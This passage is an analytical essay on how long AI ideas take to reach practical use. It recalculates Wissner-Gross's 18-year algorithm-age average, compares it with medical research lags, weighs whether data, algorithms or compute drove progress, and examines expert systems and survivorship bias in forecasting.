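Most people associate widespread use with ChatGPT, but it is a late marker for backpropagation. By 2012, networks that relied on backpropagation were already recognising speech on Android phones, though users had no reason to notice. Depending on how many users "widespread" requires, backpropagation may have reached this stage years before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Origin date | To 1992, fraud detection | To 1996, cheque reading | To 2012, AlexNet | To 2022, ChatGPT |
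|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970, Linnainmaa | 22 years | 26 years | 42 years | 52 years |
| 1974, Werbos | 18 years | 22 years | 38 years | 48 years |
| 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues | 6 years | 10 years | 26 years | 36 years |

The end date affects the lag more than the origin date does here. Moving the origin from 1970 to 1986 takes 16 years off every lag, while moving the end from 1992 to 2022 adds 30 years.

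The table has no column for a measurable economic effect because the date would depend almost entirely on how large an effect was required. American Banker reported that Mellon Bank's investigators used to find one fraudulent transaction a week from about 150 phone calls a day. With a neural network from the company Nestor, they found four a day from about 120 calls, and the bank expected its fraud losses to fall by 40% in 1993. That is a measurable effect on one bank, whereas Brooks's standard is a reshaped world economy. If deployment at scale began in 2012, his fifty years would end in 2062.

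The right column depends on what the forecast is about. Bouchard's claim concerned when AGI would exist, not when most people would use it, so a lag that ends with ChatGPT's popularity includes adoption time that is irrelevant to the claim. Fraud detection is a poor match because it was a narrow task, and a new idea could prove useful in a narrow task long before it led to AGI. AlexNet, Bouchard's own choice, is a reasonable compromise, though it was also good at only one thing.

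### Systems that combine many ideas

None of these systems used backpropagation alone. The cheque reader also needed a way to separate the characters and a set of rules for valid amounts. LeCun and colleagues attribute AlexNet's success to four other factors. It ran on graphics processors, which had made it possible to train networks 10 or 20 times faster. Its units used a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its developers enlarged the training set with distorted copies of the pictures and used a new technique called dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

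A system that arrives in year *E* and combines ideas from the years *o*₁ to *o*ₙ has a lag for each of them. The longest and shortest are

$$L_{\text{first}} = E - \min(o_1, \dots, o_n), \qquad L_{\text{last}} = E - \max(o_1, \dots, o_n)$$

The lag to ChatGPT is 79 years if measured from the first computational neurons in 1943, 52 years from backpropagation in 1970, and 4 years from the first GPT model in 2018. The 79-year lag shows how long it can take to develop the other ideas that an early one needs, while the 4-year lag shows how quickly people can build a system once they have the last major piece.

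Someone who thinks AGI needs only one more idea has a reason to prefer the shorter lag. Backpropagation was held back by a lack of fast chips and large collections of labelled pictures, but the hardware and data for the next idea may already exist. This is a serious argument for short timelines, but it has two weaknesses. The missing idea may need hardware or data that nobody has yet, or a further idea that nobody has thought of. Counting from the last ingredient also always gives the shortest possible lag. Dropout was new in 2012, so AlexNet's lag from its last ingredient is close to zero, but this doesn't show that AI ideas produce results immediately.

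A forecaster can avoid such absurd results by counting only the ideas that a system needed. That requires judging what would have happened without each idea. AlexNet might have won by less without dropout, or researchers might have found a substitute, but they could not have trained a network of that size without an efficient way to compute gradients.

### What medical researchers found

Medicine has better records than AI, because trials, patents and drug approvals all have recorded dates. There is also a financial reason to measure lags in medicine. One British estimate put the annual return from the health benefits of heart-disease research at 9%, assuming that results took 17 years to reach patients. A lag of 10 years would raise the return to 13%, and a lag of 25 years would lower it to 6%.

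The 17-year figure often appears as the average lag for all medical research. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, investigated what it meant. They searched four databases, followed citations in both directions, and found 23 papers that quantified a lag. They recorded where each paper's measurement started and ended, and found that few of the papers were comparable.

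Three of the sources gave a lag of 17 years, but for different intervals. Balas and Boren estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding up the results of separate studies that each covered one phase. Grant and colleagues traced five advances in newborn care back through four generations of cited papers. Three of the five took 17 years, and the others took 13 and 21. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suggest that the figures may agree because citation indexes and people's memories do not go back far enough to capture longer lags.

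Only one of the studies measured the lag up to use in practice. Most of the others stopped at a publication, an official guideline or an approval, which are easier to date but can be a poor guide to what doctors do. For 25 years, doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine as a precaution after heart attacks without any evidence that it worked. The lags also varied widely. In one set of drug histories, the time from the enabling research to the market averaged 28 years but ranged from 11 to 67.

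Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, followed seven treatments and health policies through their whole development. From nearly 200 possible marker events, they chose 11 with clear dates that they could find in available records. For their overall figures, they counted from "discovery", when somebody defined a specific intervention and selected it for testing, to the start of a national effort to introduce it in the United Kingdom.

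| Intervention | Years from "discovery" to UK implementation |
|---|---|
| Early intervention for schizophrenia | 18 |
| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug | 20 |
| Amlodipine, a heart and blood-pressure drug | 23 |
| Screening for swelling of the main abdominal artery | 26 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 48 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 49 |
| Smoking reduction | 26, 39 or 54 |

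Smoking has three lag figures because the researchers could not settle on one pair of dates. Tobacco advertising was banned on television 26 years after the first evidence that smoking harms health, and banned widely after 54 years. Widespread smoking bans came 39 years after the first evidence on passive smoking. The lag for olanzapine is 20 years, or 28 if measured from the early research to an official recommendation. Hanney and colleagues concede that, even after their work on definitions, any choice of start point is "to some extent arbitrary".

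Their method also shows how adding up stages can count overlapping years twice. A preliminary study of artery screening ran from 1984 to 1991, but the next trial began in 1989, so they counted five years for that stage instead of seven. Adding Brooks's research, deployment and economic stages together risks the same error.

The seven cases cannot give a typical lag for medicine, let alone for AI. All of them reached patients or the public, whereas other medical researchers have tracked promising findings forward and counted the failures. The team also picked cases with important British research where they expected to make quick progress. They warn against generalising from so few cases, but the drugs took less than half as long as the psychological therapies. Drug companies were under commercial pressure to move quickly, while the health service had too few trained therapists to offer the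 therapies widely. If money and staffing can change a lag this much, forecasters should be wary of applying an average from a time when AI had far less of both.

Hanney and colleagues recommend keeping the word "lag" for avoidable delay and calling the total "time elapsed", because testing a treatment takes time for good reasons. Backpropagation's 42 years include some avoidable delay, since researchers could have read Linnainmaa sooner, and some necessary time, since they could not have trained AlexNet on the computers of 1970. If a record of AI ideas gave separate dates for first publication, first convincing demonstration, first sale and widespread use, forecasters could see how long each stage took and choose the interval that fits their question.

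## Recalculating a published average of 18 years

Medical researchers reached their 17-year figure by measuring three different intervals. A similar average for AI comes from just six cases. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay for the website Edge, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross asked why the AI revolution had taken so long. He paired six publicised advances with the algorithm behind each and found that the algorithms were on average about 18 years old at the time. The datasets were on average less than three years old, so he suggested that AI had lacked data rather than ideas. Quanto (2016) opened a summary of the essay, also called *Datasets Over Algorithms*, with the two averages.

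### The six cases

The essay mostly gives ages, and subtracting them from the dates of the advances gives the years of origin.

| Advance | Algorithm and its origin | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, 1983 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation, 1988 | 17 years | 0 years |
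| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet labels images, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | 23 years | 2 years |
| Mean | | 18.2 years | 2.7 years |

The algorithms do very different jobs:

- A hidden Markov model treats speech as the audible product of a hidden sequence of states, such as parts of sounds, and finds the most probable sequence.
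- NegaScout looks ahead through possible chess moves, assumes that the first one it examines is the best, and runs quick checks to confirm that the others are worse.
- Statistical machine translation learns from existing translations which words and phrases tend to correspond, then picks the most probable rendering of a new sentence.
- A mixture of experts trains several models for different kinds of input, along with a further model that decides how much weight each one gets.
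- A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears.
- Q-learning estimates, by trial and error, how much future reward each action will bring in each situation.

The ages of the six algorithms add up to 109 years, which gives an average of 18.2. The arithmetic is correct, so any disagreement has to be about the dates.

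### Earlier and later origins

Most of the algorithms have older precursors. Leonard Baum and Ted Petrie published the mathematics of hidden Markov models in 1966. Their paper was pure statistics, and researchers didn't apply the method to speech until around 1975, so the 1966 date has the same weakness as dating backpropagation to Linnainmaa's thesis. For Deep Blue, a forecaster could go back to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess. Shannon proposed looking ahead through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, as Deep Blue did, but NegaScout's shortcuts came much later. Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum on translation is an even looser match. Weaver suggested that translation might resemble code-breaking and that statistics could help, but he gave no procedure a programmer could follow.

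The case for an earlier date is stronger for the two most recent advances. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 already had layers of detectors repeated across the image, although it did not learn by backpropagation. For Q-learning, 1989 is the better date because Christopher Watkins set out the method in his doctoral thesis that year, and the 1992 paper mainly added a full proof that it converges on the right values.

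A forecaster could also move the origin dates later and count from the variant that each system used. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list NegaScout among several ideas that they took from earlier chess programs. Deep Blue's search software grew out of new software they had written for its predecessor, Deep Thought 2, which was playing in public by 1991. Google's translation system used a phrase-based method that researchers had put into its standard form by 2003. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014. DeepMind first described its combination of Q-learning with a deep neural network in 2013. The essay does not name the 1994 speech system, so the forecaster cannot date its variant and has to keep 1984.

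Watson is an awkward case because it did not use a mixture of experts in the usual sense. In *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, Gondek, Lally and colleagues explain that, to choose between candidate answers, they divided questions into classes by hand and trained a separate model for each class. They remark that a program could have learned the divisions, as a mixture of experts does. The models used logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* describes Watson as learning which of its modules work best for a given question and answer, so Wissner-Gross's label is a reasonable analogy. But the lag would be over fifty years if counted from logistic regression, which dates from the 1950s at the latest, and four years if counted from the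 start of IBM's Watson project in 2007.

| Advance | Earliest origin | Wissner-Gross's origin | Latest origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 1966: 28 years | 1984: 10 years | 1984: 10 years |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 1950: 47 years | 1983: 14 years | 1991: 6 years |
| Translation, 2005 | 1949: 56 years | 1988: 17 years | 2003: 2 years |
| Watson, 2011 | 1991: 20 years | 1991: 20 years | 2007: 4 years |
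| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 1980: 34 years | 1989: 25 years | 2014: 0 years |
| Atari games, 2015 | 1989: 26 years | 1992: 23 years | 2013: 2 years |
| Mean | 35.2 years | 18.2 years | 4.0 years |

The mean for the same six successes can therefore be anything from 4 to 35 years. That range is much wider than the statistical uncertainty. If the six cases were a random sample, which they are not, a 95% confidence interval around Wissner-Gross's mean would run from about 12 to 24 years.

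Both extremes are poor guides to how long an idea takes to mature. Counting from a memorandum that contains no method starts very early, and GoogLeNet's lag of zero is as uninformative as AlexNet's lag from dropout. A reasonable middle rule is to count from the first full statement, within AI, of the method the essay names. This gives origin dates of roughly 1975, 1983, 1988, 1991, 1989 and 1989, and a mean lag of 20.2 years. Wissner-Gross's average of 18 years is close to this, so it is a fair summary of his six cases if "origin" means the first full statement of the method within AI.

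### Did the advances happen when the essay says they did?

Deep Blue and Watson won public contests on known dates. The speech case is much weaker, because in 1994 machines did not recognise spontaneous speech as well as people did.

In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) compared the best published machine results with human listeners' results on six collections of recordings. Machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clear speech read aloud, and they fell even further behind on spontaneous speech. Even on strings of spoken digits, the best machine got 0.72% of the strings wrong, 80 times the human rate of 0.009%.

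The dataset the essay names does not fit the claim either. Lippmann lists the *Wall Street Journal* recordings as read sentences, which are not spontaneous speech. Ebel and Picone (1995), in *Human Speech Recognition Performance on the 1994 CSR Spoke 10*, found that listeners got about 1% of the words wrong on sentences from one of the 1994 tests and coped with noise far better than machines did. For the following year's test, Deshmukh, Ganapathiraju and colleagues, in *Human speech recognition performance on the 1995 CSR Hub*, report a human error rate of 0.5%. That rate comes from combining several listeners' answers, which Lippmann says can halve the errors, but halving does not account for a tenfold gap.

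American government tests at the time did include some spontaneous speech. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) lists air-travel enquiries as one of the two collections that researchers had concentrated on until then. Pallett reports that the vocabularies for these enquiries in the next round of tests typically had fewer than 2,000 words. A system could do well on them and still be very poor at following an ordinary conversation.

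Machines approached human accuracy on conversations more than twenty years later. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) report that the error rate on Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone calls, had fallen in a few years from 14% to 5.8%, a rate researchers believed was close to human performance. Stolcke goes further in *Humans versus machines*, describing systems from Microsoft and IBM as on a par with people on the old government test sets.

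With 2017 as the end date and Wissner-Gross's origin of 1984, the speech lag grows from 10 years to 33, and the mean of the six lags rises to 22.0 years. With the earliest origins instead, the mean rises to 39.0 years. The later end date also means that a hidden Markov model is no longer the obvious algorithm to count from, because the systems of 2017 depended on deep neural networks.

The Atari date depends on a threshold. DeepMind counted its program as human-level on a game if it scored at least 75% of a professional tester's score, and the program met that standard on 29 of 49 games. In 2020 the company announced a program that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger set. Using that date would make the lag 28 years from 1992, instead of 23. Google's translation result has no threshold. The essay calls it "breakthrough performance", but how much better a translation must be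 to count as a breakthrough is subjective.

### Were datasets the bottleneck?

Wissner-Gross hypothesized that AI had the algorithms but lacked the data. If so, advances should have followed soon after the data arrived, and they did. This inference is sensible if the ages of algorithms and datasets are measured the same way, but his were not. He dated algorithms from an early publication of the general method and datasets from the particular edition that each system used. Watson's documents, for example, count as one year old because IBM had updated them in 2010, although Wikipedia, one of the sources, began in 2001.

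Dating the algorithms and datasets in the same way removes most of the difference between their ages. If each algorithm is dated by the variant used, the average age is 4.0 years for the algorithms and 2.7 for the datasets, so the ratio falls from nearly 7 to about 1.5. For Deep Blue the two ages are equal, because Deep Thought 2 already had both the search software and the database of grandmaster games by 1991.

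The datasets can also be dated from their predecessors. Lippmann lists a collection of spoken digits from 1984, the year Wissner-Gross gives for the speech algorithm. IBM's researchers were already using the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament when they proposed the statistical method of translation in the late 1980s. Using 1984, 1988 and 2001 for speech, translation and Watson, and keeping the other three dates, raises the average age of the datasets from 2.7 to 8.2 years. The age of the speech dataset rises further if its end date is also corrected. Switchboard dates from 1992, so it was 25 years old when machines came close to human accuracy on it, though they had also learned from larger collections released since 2004.

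We would also expect the data to be recent if data were never scarce. A team building a system that translates text or wins quizzes will gather fresh text as part of the project, so the text will always be new when the system succeeds. Google, for example, collected its pages in the year of its success. The data would be just as recent if the real obstacle had been computing power.

Deep Blue allows a direct check, because the team used the same game database in both matches against Kasparov and changed other things. The database held 700,000 games, and the program used it to favour opening moves that strong players had often chosen. The bonus for such a move could be worth up to half a pawn, and the machine only occasionally played one without searching first. Deep Blue lost the 1996 match 4–2. For the 1997 rematch, the team increased the number of chess chips from 216 to 480 and redesigned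 the chip to recognise over 8,000 features of a position instead of about 6,400. Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5. Campbell and colleagues describe the search and the evaluation of positions as critical, and mention the game database among other factors that "also played a role". Kasparov may have played worse the second time, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does not support the idea that a lack of recorded games had delayed Deep Blue's success.

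Even if a lack of data had held back all six advances, it would not follow that giving priority to datasets could speed up breakthroughs tenfold, as Wissner-Gross suggested it might. The 2.7 years start when a dataset is ready, so they leave out the time it takes to think of it, fund it and build it. They also come only from datasets that led to a celebrated success. Estimating what a new dataset is worth would require including those that led nowhere.

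### The best case for the dataset hypothesis

Wissner-Gross wrote in the essay that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative works at a human level, complete standardised examinations or even pass the Turing test within a few years. The prediction has held up well, in that language models trained on huge collections of text were passing difficult examinations within a decade. But the existing algorithms and hardware were less adequate than he suggested. The transformer, the network design behind these models, appeared in 2017, and training them took far more computing power than anyone was using in 2016.

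Research incentives also support him. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros recalls that data "didn't really get much respect" and that researchers needed new algorithms to publish papers. A field that neglects data could easily be short of it. Datasets are also useful for comparing methods. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that benchmarking, in which researchers compete on shared tests, set the stage for deep learning. A dataset like ImageNet gave the field both examples to learn from and an agreed way to tell which method was better.

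Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* extends the hypothesis to language models. It attributes their development to four breakthroughs that each opened up a new source of data: labelled images for deep networks, web text for transformers, human ratings for chatbots, and automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers for reasoning models. It argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. It also describes a team that spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the transformer but only matched the transformer's performance on the same data.

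These examples are persuasive evidence that data matter, but they do not show that breakthroughs come soon after data become available. The web had been growing for over twenty years when transformers arrived, and compilers date from the 1950s. In both cases, the data existed long before there was a method and enough computing power to exploit them.

### Later tests

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided the improvement in image classification on ImageNet among computing power, data and algorithms. They used Shapley values, which average how much each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Algorithms were about as important as computing power, and they helped mostly by reducing the need for computation rather than data. ImageNet may have set off this progress, but the later gains needed new methods. The study cannot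 show how vision research would have fared without ImageNet.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that people credit algorithms with gains in language models that come from better data. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but gets much better results. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to larger collections of text that match the tested skills more closely. He admits that he has little detailed evidence and proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data to see which change helps more.

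*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment much like this. The researchers chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

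This is the best direct evidence for the importance of data, though the gains from data and from recipes are hard to separate cleanly. If the two gains were independent, changing both would reduce the computation by a factor of about 44. The researchers measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. They also point out that small models have little room for useless text and so benefit more from careful selection, while many improvements to the recipes are meant to make much larger training runs possible.

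*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to take that warning seriously. Most of the innovations it tested brought small gains, which together came to less than a factor of ten. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the estimated improvement came from two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation: the move to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a training run of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. The researchers' own summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, concludes that much apparent progress in algorithms may come from using more computing power.

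That would make computing power the bottleneck, as it seems to have been for Deep Blue. But the estimates for today's largest models extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Epoch AI regards the evidence as only suggestive. It thinks data quality and scale both matter, and that better data more easily explains why models have recently improved without much growth in training computation.

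Most of the data collections in the experiment on Patel's website are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and the later ones are better mainly because their makers filtered the pages more cleverly. One of the filters is a trained model that predicts which pages will be useful. A forecaster measuring a lag from the arrival of the data would therefore have to choose between the year the pages appeared, the year someone archived them and the year someone found a good way to filter them.

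## Deciding which ideas to count: expert systems and other abandoned approaches

Wissner-Gross chose the six algorithms in his average by starting from famous advances and looking back for the algorithm behind each, so an idea that came to nothing could not have made his list. This leads to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from successes alone when failures were also possible.

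Suppose researchers propose ten ideas in the same year. Three become working technology, after 10, 20 and 30 years, and the other seven never do. Someone who traces the three successes back to their origins will find an average lag of 20 years, which is correct for those three. But predicting that the next idea will also take about 20 years ignores the most likely outcome, that it never becomes working technology. A forecaster also needs the success fraction, the share of ideas that ever become working technology. Here it is 30%, which can't be learned by studying only the three successes.

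Estimating the success fraction requires a list that includes failed ideas and a criterion for failure. Expert systems, for example, are hard to classify. Many people now regard them as a dead end, but they were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s and reached paying users sooner after their origin than backpropagation did.

### How an expert system works

An expert system makes decisions by applying rules that its builders have collected from human specialists. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, describes a programming language for such systems that has three parts:

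- The rule memory holds if-then statements.
- The working memory holds the facts of the case at hand.
- The interpreter, or inference engine, finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, carries out one of them, and starts again with the changed facts.

Imagine a system that checks orders for computers. A customer has ordered a disk drive but has forgotten the controller, the circuit board that runs it. The cabinet has one free slot. The system has three rules:

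1. If the order has a disk drive and no controller, add a controller.
2. If the order has a controller outside the cabinet and a slot is free, put the controller in the slot.
3. If the controller is in the cabinet and the drive is unconnected, connect them with a cable.

At first, only rule 1 matches the facts, so the engine adds a controller to the order. Rule 2 then matches instead, so the engine puts the controller in the free slot. That makes rule 3 match, and the engine connects the drive. On the next cycle no rule matches, so the engine stops, and the order is complete.

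The facts determined the order in which the engine applied the rules, so the rules could have been written in any order. A programmer could add a fourth rule to handle a full cabinet without changing the other three. Working from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining. Other systems use backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion and looks for facts that would establish it.

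Real rules are longer. One that McDermott prints has eight conditions, and it only determines when the program checks for panel space for a device that connects terminals. When several rules match at once, the interpreter prefers a rule that tests everything another rule tests, and more, on the assumption that the more specific rule fits the situation better.

### From DENDRAL to XCON

The usual starting point is DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from their formulas and from measurements of their fragments. A bibliography by Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project (1979) lists a general outline of the system that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote in April 1965. Lederberg developed the system with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), which both men co-wrote, calls the program the first expert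 system for forming scientific hypotheses.

*A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) dates the emergence of expert systems as a distinct line to around the late 1970s, but reports considerable argument about when and where it began. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the phrase "expert system" came into general use only about 1975. But the name is a poor guide to the approach's origin, as it was for backpropagation, and 1965 is a reasonable date.

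MYCIN, which a Stanford team began in 1972, recommended treatments for blood infections and meningitis. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study* describes a test in which eight judges rated its advice on ten cases and that of five members of the Stanford medical faculty, a resident, a research fellow and a student. MYCIN received the highest score, more than twice the student's. The Stanford researchers later removed the medical rules and kept the reasoning part as a "shell", to which people could add rules about other subjects.

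The best-known commercial system was XCON, which its academic developers called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers from a catalogue of about 400, and many orders arrived with parts that were missing or did not work together. DEC had tried several times to automate the checking with ordinary programs and failed. McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, visited the company in December 1978. By April 1979, after about three months of one person's work, he had a prototype with about 250 rules. By the end of September, the program had about 750. In a test that autumn, six experts checked its output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. DEC used the program regularly from January 1980.

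The lag from DENDRAL's outline to XCON's regular use was 15 years. Backpropagation took 22 years to go from Linnainmaa's thesis to commercial fraud detection.

Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and that it saved an estimated $25 million a year. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Even $25 million a year would be a large return on a program that one researcher had built in less than a year.

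### What happened to the early systems

Keeping thousands of rules up to date was expensive, though the three-rule example makes changes look easy. *R1 And Beyond*, a 1984 account by the DEC engineer Polit, called maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. The group that took XCON over from the university needed about a year and a lot of help. By then the program had about 1,000 rules, and it soon had 2,500. By 1989, DEC was employing 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. Other companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts also had to hire new experts to maintain them, and few could afford a staff like DEC's.

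The companies that sold the technology did badly. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) follows four prominent ones and finds that none still exists. Customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge, but the vendors sold empty shells. Makers of special workstations for AI programs lost their market to cheaper general-purpose machines.

The companies that used the technology had a different experience. In its review of 1989, the trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies reported that they had been growing more confident for three years, although most of their computing departments were still sceptical. A newsletter about expert systems had an interest in good news, but published papers support its account. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers describing them had appeared since 1986.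 In Britain, by contrast, the survey in *The use of expert systems in business transformation* found very little use of the technology, and that use was often for routine work.

None of this shows how many systems lasted. A company that has switched off an expert system has little reason to publish a paper about it, so a count based on publications will consist largely of successes. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, avoided this problem by starting from a 1987 catalogue of commercial systems and finding out by telephone what had become of them. By 1992, most were disused or abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

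This is much better evidence than the 440 success stories, with two reservations. Gill could study only the systems he could locate, and those of defunct companies were presumably the hardest to find, so the true share of survivors may be less than a third. He also did not compare these systems with ordinary business programs from 1987, many of which must have gone out of use by 1992 too.

Gill found that many expert systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, developers left, the handover to maintenance went wrong, or the company's priorities changed. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain their short lives. Senator puts more weight on technical weaknesses: expert systems were unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, lacked common sense and could not learn. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a program that cannot learn needs people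 to keep updating it, so losing its developers does more damage than it would to a program that can learn.

### Failure, success or absorption

A forecaster who includes expert systems in a record of AI ideas must categorize them, and their history fits at least three categories. Adding expert systems to Wissner-Gross's six cases, whose lags averaged 18.2 years, shows the effect of each category.

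| How the forecaster codes expert systems | Lag | Average lag | Ideas that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure | None | 18.2 years | 6 of 7 |
| A success that later went out of use | 15 years | 17.7 years | 7 of 7 |
| Absorbed into ordinary software by 1995 | 30 years | 19.9 years | 7 of 7 |

The last column shows only that the choice of category decides whether expert systems count against the success fraction. It does not estimate AI's success rate, since the first six ideas were on the list because they had succeeded. Coding expert systems as a success can also shorten the average lag, especially when the list is short. If the only other idea is backpropagation, with a lag of 42 years, adding expert systems reduces the average to 28.5 years.

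Expert systems are conventionally coded as a failure. A lecture at the Naval Postgraduate School (2025) still describes their rise in the 1970s and fall in the 1980s, with the caveat that it oversimplifies. Coding them as a failure is easiest to defend if the record is about progress towards general intelligence. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions, but only within a narrow field. The most ambitious attempt to go further was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the 1980s. He planned to write down everyday knowledge until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading, and expected this to take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without fulfilling the plan.

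If arrival means first commercial use, expert systems count as a success, because DEC used XCON for real orders. Their later decline doesn't change that. Steam locomotives also went out of use, but they had still worked.

The case for absorption is that the technology is still in use under other names. Senator reports that Oracle and other database systems absorbed rule-based processing as a feature. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, equates the core of an expert system with what people now call a rules engine. The border with ordinary software was already unclear when Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted in *Expert Systems* that a payroll program might be considered an expert system because it embodies knowledge of accounting and taxes. If it is one, expert systems are everywhere. This category's weakness is that absorption has no clear date. The year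 1995 in the table is only an illustration, and a different year could move the average in either direction.

Applying the same standard to every idea matters more than how expert systems are classified. If fraud detection in 1992 counts as the arrival of backpropagation, then checking computer orders in 1980 has to count as the arrival of expert systems. If arrival requires lasting and widespread use, expert systems probably fail, but backpropagation's lag also becomes much longer. A forecaster who judges backpropagation by its first commercial use and expert systems by their later decline biases the comparison in favour of neural networks.

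How finely ideas are divided can cause the same kind of bias. Bouchard's three examples, connectionism, backpropagation and language models, all belong to neural network research. If they count as three successes and expert systems count as one failure, the success fraction is 75%. If each line of research counts once, it is 50%. Historians usually know the successful line in more detail, so they tend to divide it into more pieces.

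### Verdicts that later changed

Someone making a list of AI ideas in the mid-1970s would probably have put neural networks among the failures. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that simple networks could not compute some elementary functions. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, the most widely adopted of the period, never mentioned neural networks. Elaine Rich gave them two sentences in 1983, writing that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had met with no success. Brooks recalls that people declared the approach dead many times. Schmidhuber's history shows that some researchers kept working on it throughout, but a forecaster who relied on the leading textbooks would not have known.

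Opinions of expert systems changed just as much, and faster. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), which researched computing for its member organisations, judged that expert systems were still primitive and would not revolutionise data processing within five years. Four years later, the foundation (1987) called them a major step forward and warned that the chance to gain a competitive advantage from them would be brief.

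| Year | Expert systems | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Working in laboratories | Missing from the leading textbook |
| 1983 | Still primitive, according to Butler Cox | No success, according to Rich |
| 1987 | In use in many industries | Reviving after the experiments of 1986 |
| Late 1990s | Out of fashion, many systems abandoned | Reading cheques, but unpopular with researchers |
| 2026 | A failed technology to many people | The basis of the leading AI systems |

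A fixed deadline would not have prevented the mistake about neural networks. A 30-year deadline, counted from the first computational neurons in 1943, would have classed neural networks as a failed idea in 1973, 39 years before AlexNet. The deadline would have to be nearly 70 years to get this one case right, and few ideas in AI are old enough to be judged that way.

Never calling an idea a failure is no better, because it would make the success fraction meaningless. Recording what is known on a stated date is more honest. For example, expert systems reached commercial use in 1980 and had mostly lost their separate market by the 1990s. Cyc had not reached its goal by 2024, when a private company was still developing it. Such an entry leaves open whether Cyc has failed or is merely unfinished, and there are statistical methods for such cases.

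Recent work gives some reason to reconsider the verdict on symbolic methods, which are based on explicit rules and logic and include expert systems. Senator notes that a July 2025 white paper listed neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, among six possible futures for AI research. Some combined systems already work. AlphaProof, a mathematics program that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, uses a neural network to propose proof steps and a formal proof checker, Lean, to test whether each step is valid.

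AlphaProof is a success for formal logic but much weaker evidence for expert systems. Its proof checker applies the same general rules to every problem. XCON's rules came from interviews with specialists, and people had to revise them whenever DEC changed its products. In AlphaProof, a neural network learns the part that corresponds to a specialist's judgement. A forecaster should therefore no longer code "symbolic AI" as a failure, but can still code "rules that experts dictate" as one.

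### Ideas that are famous for having waited

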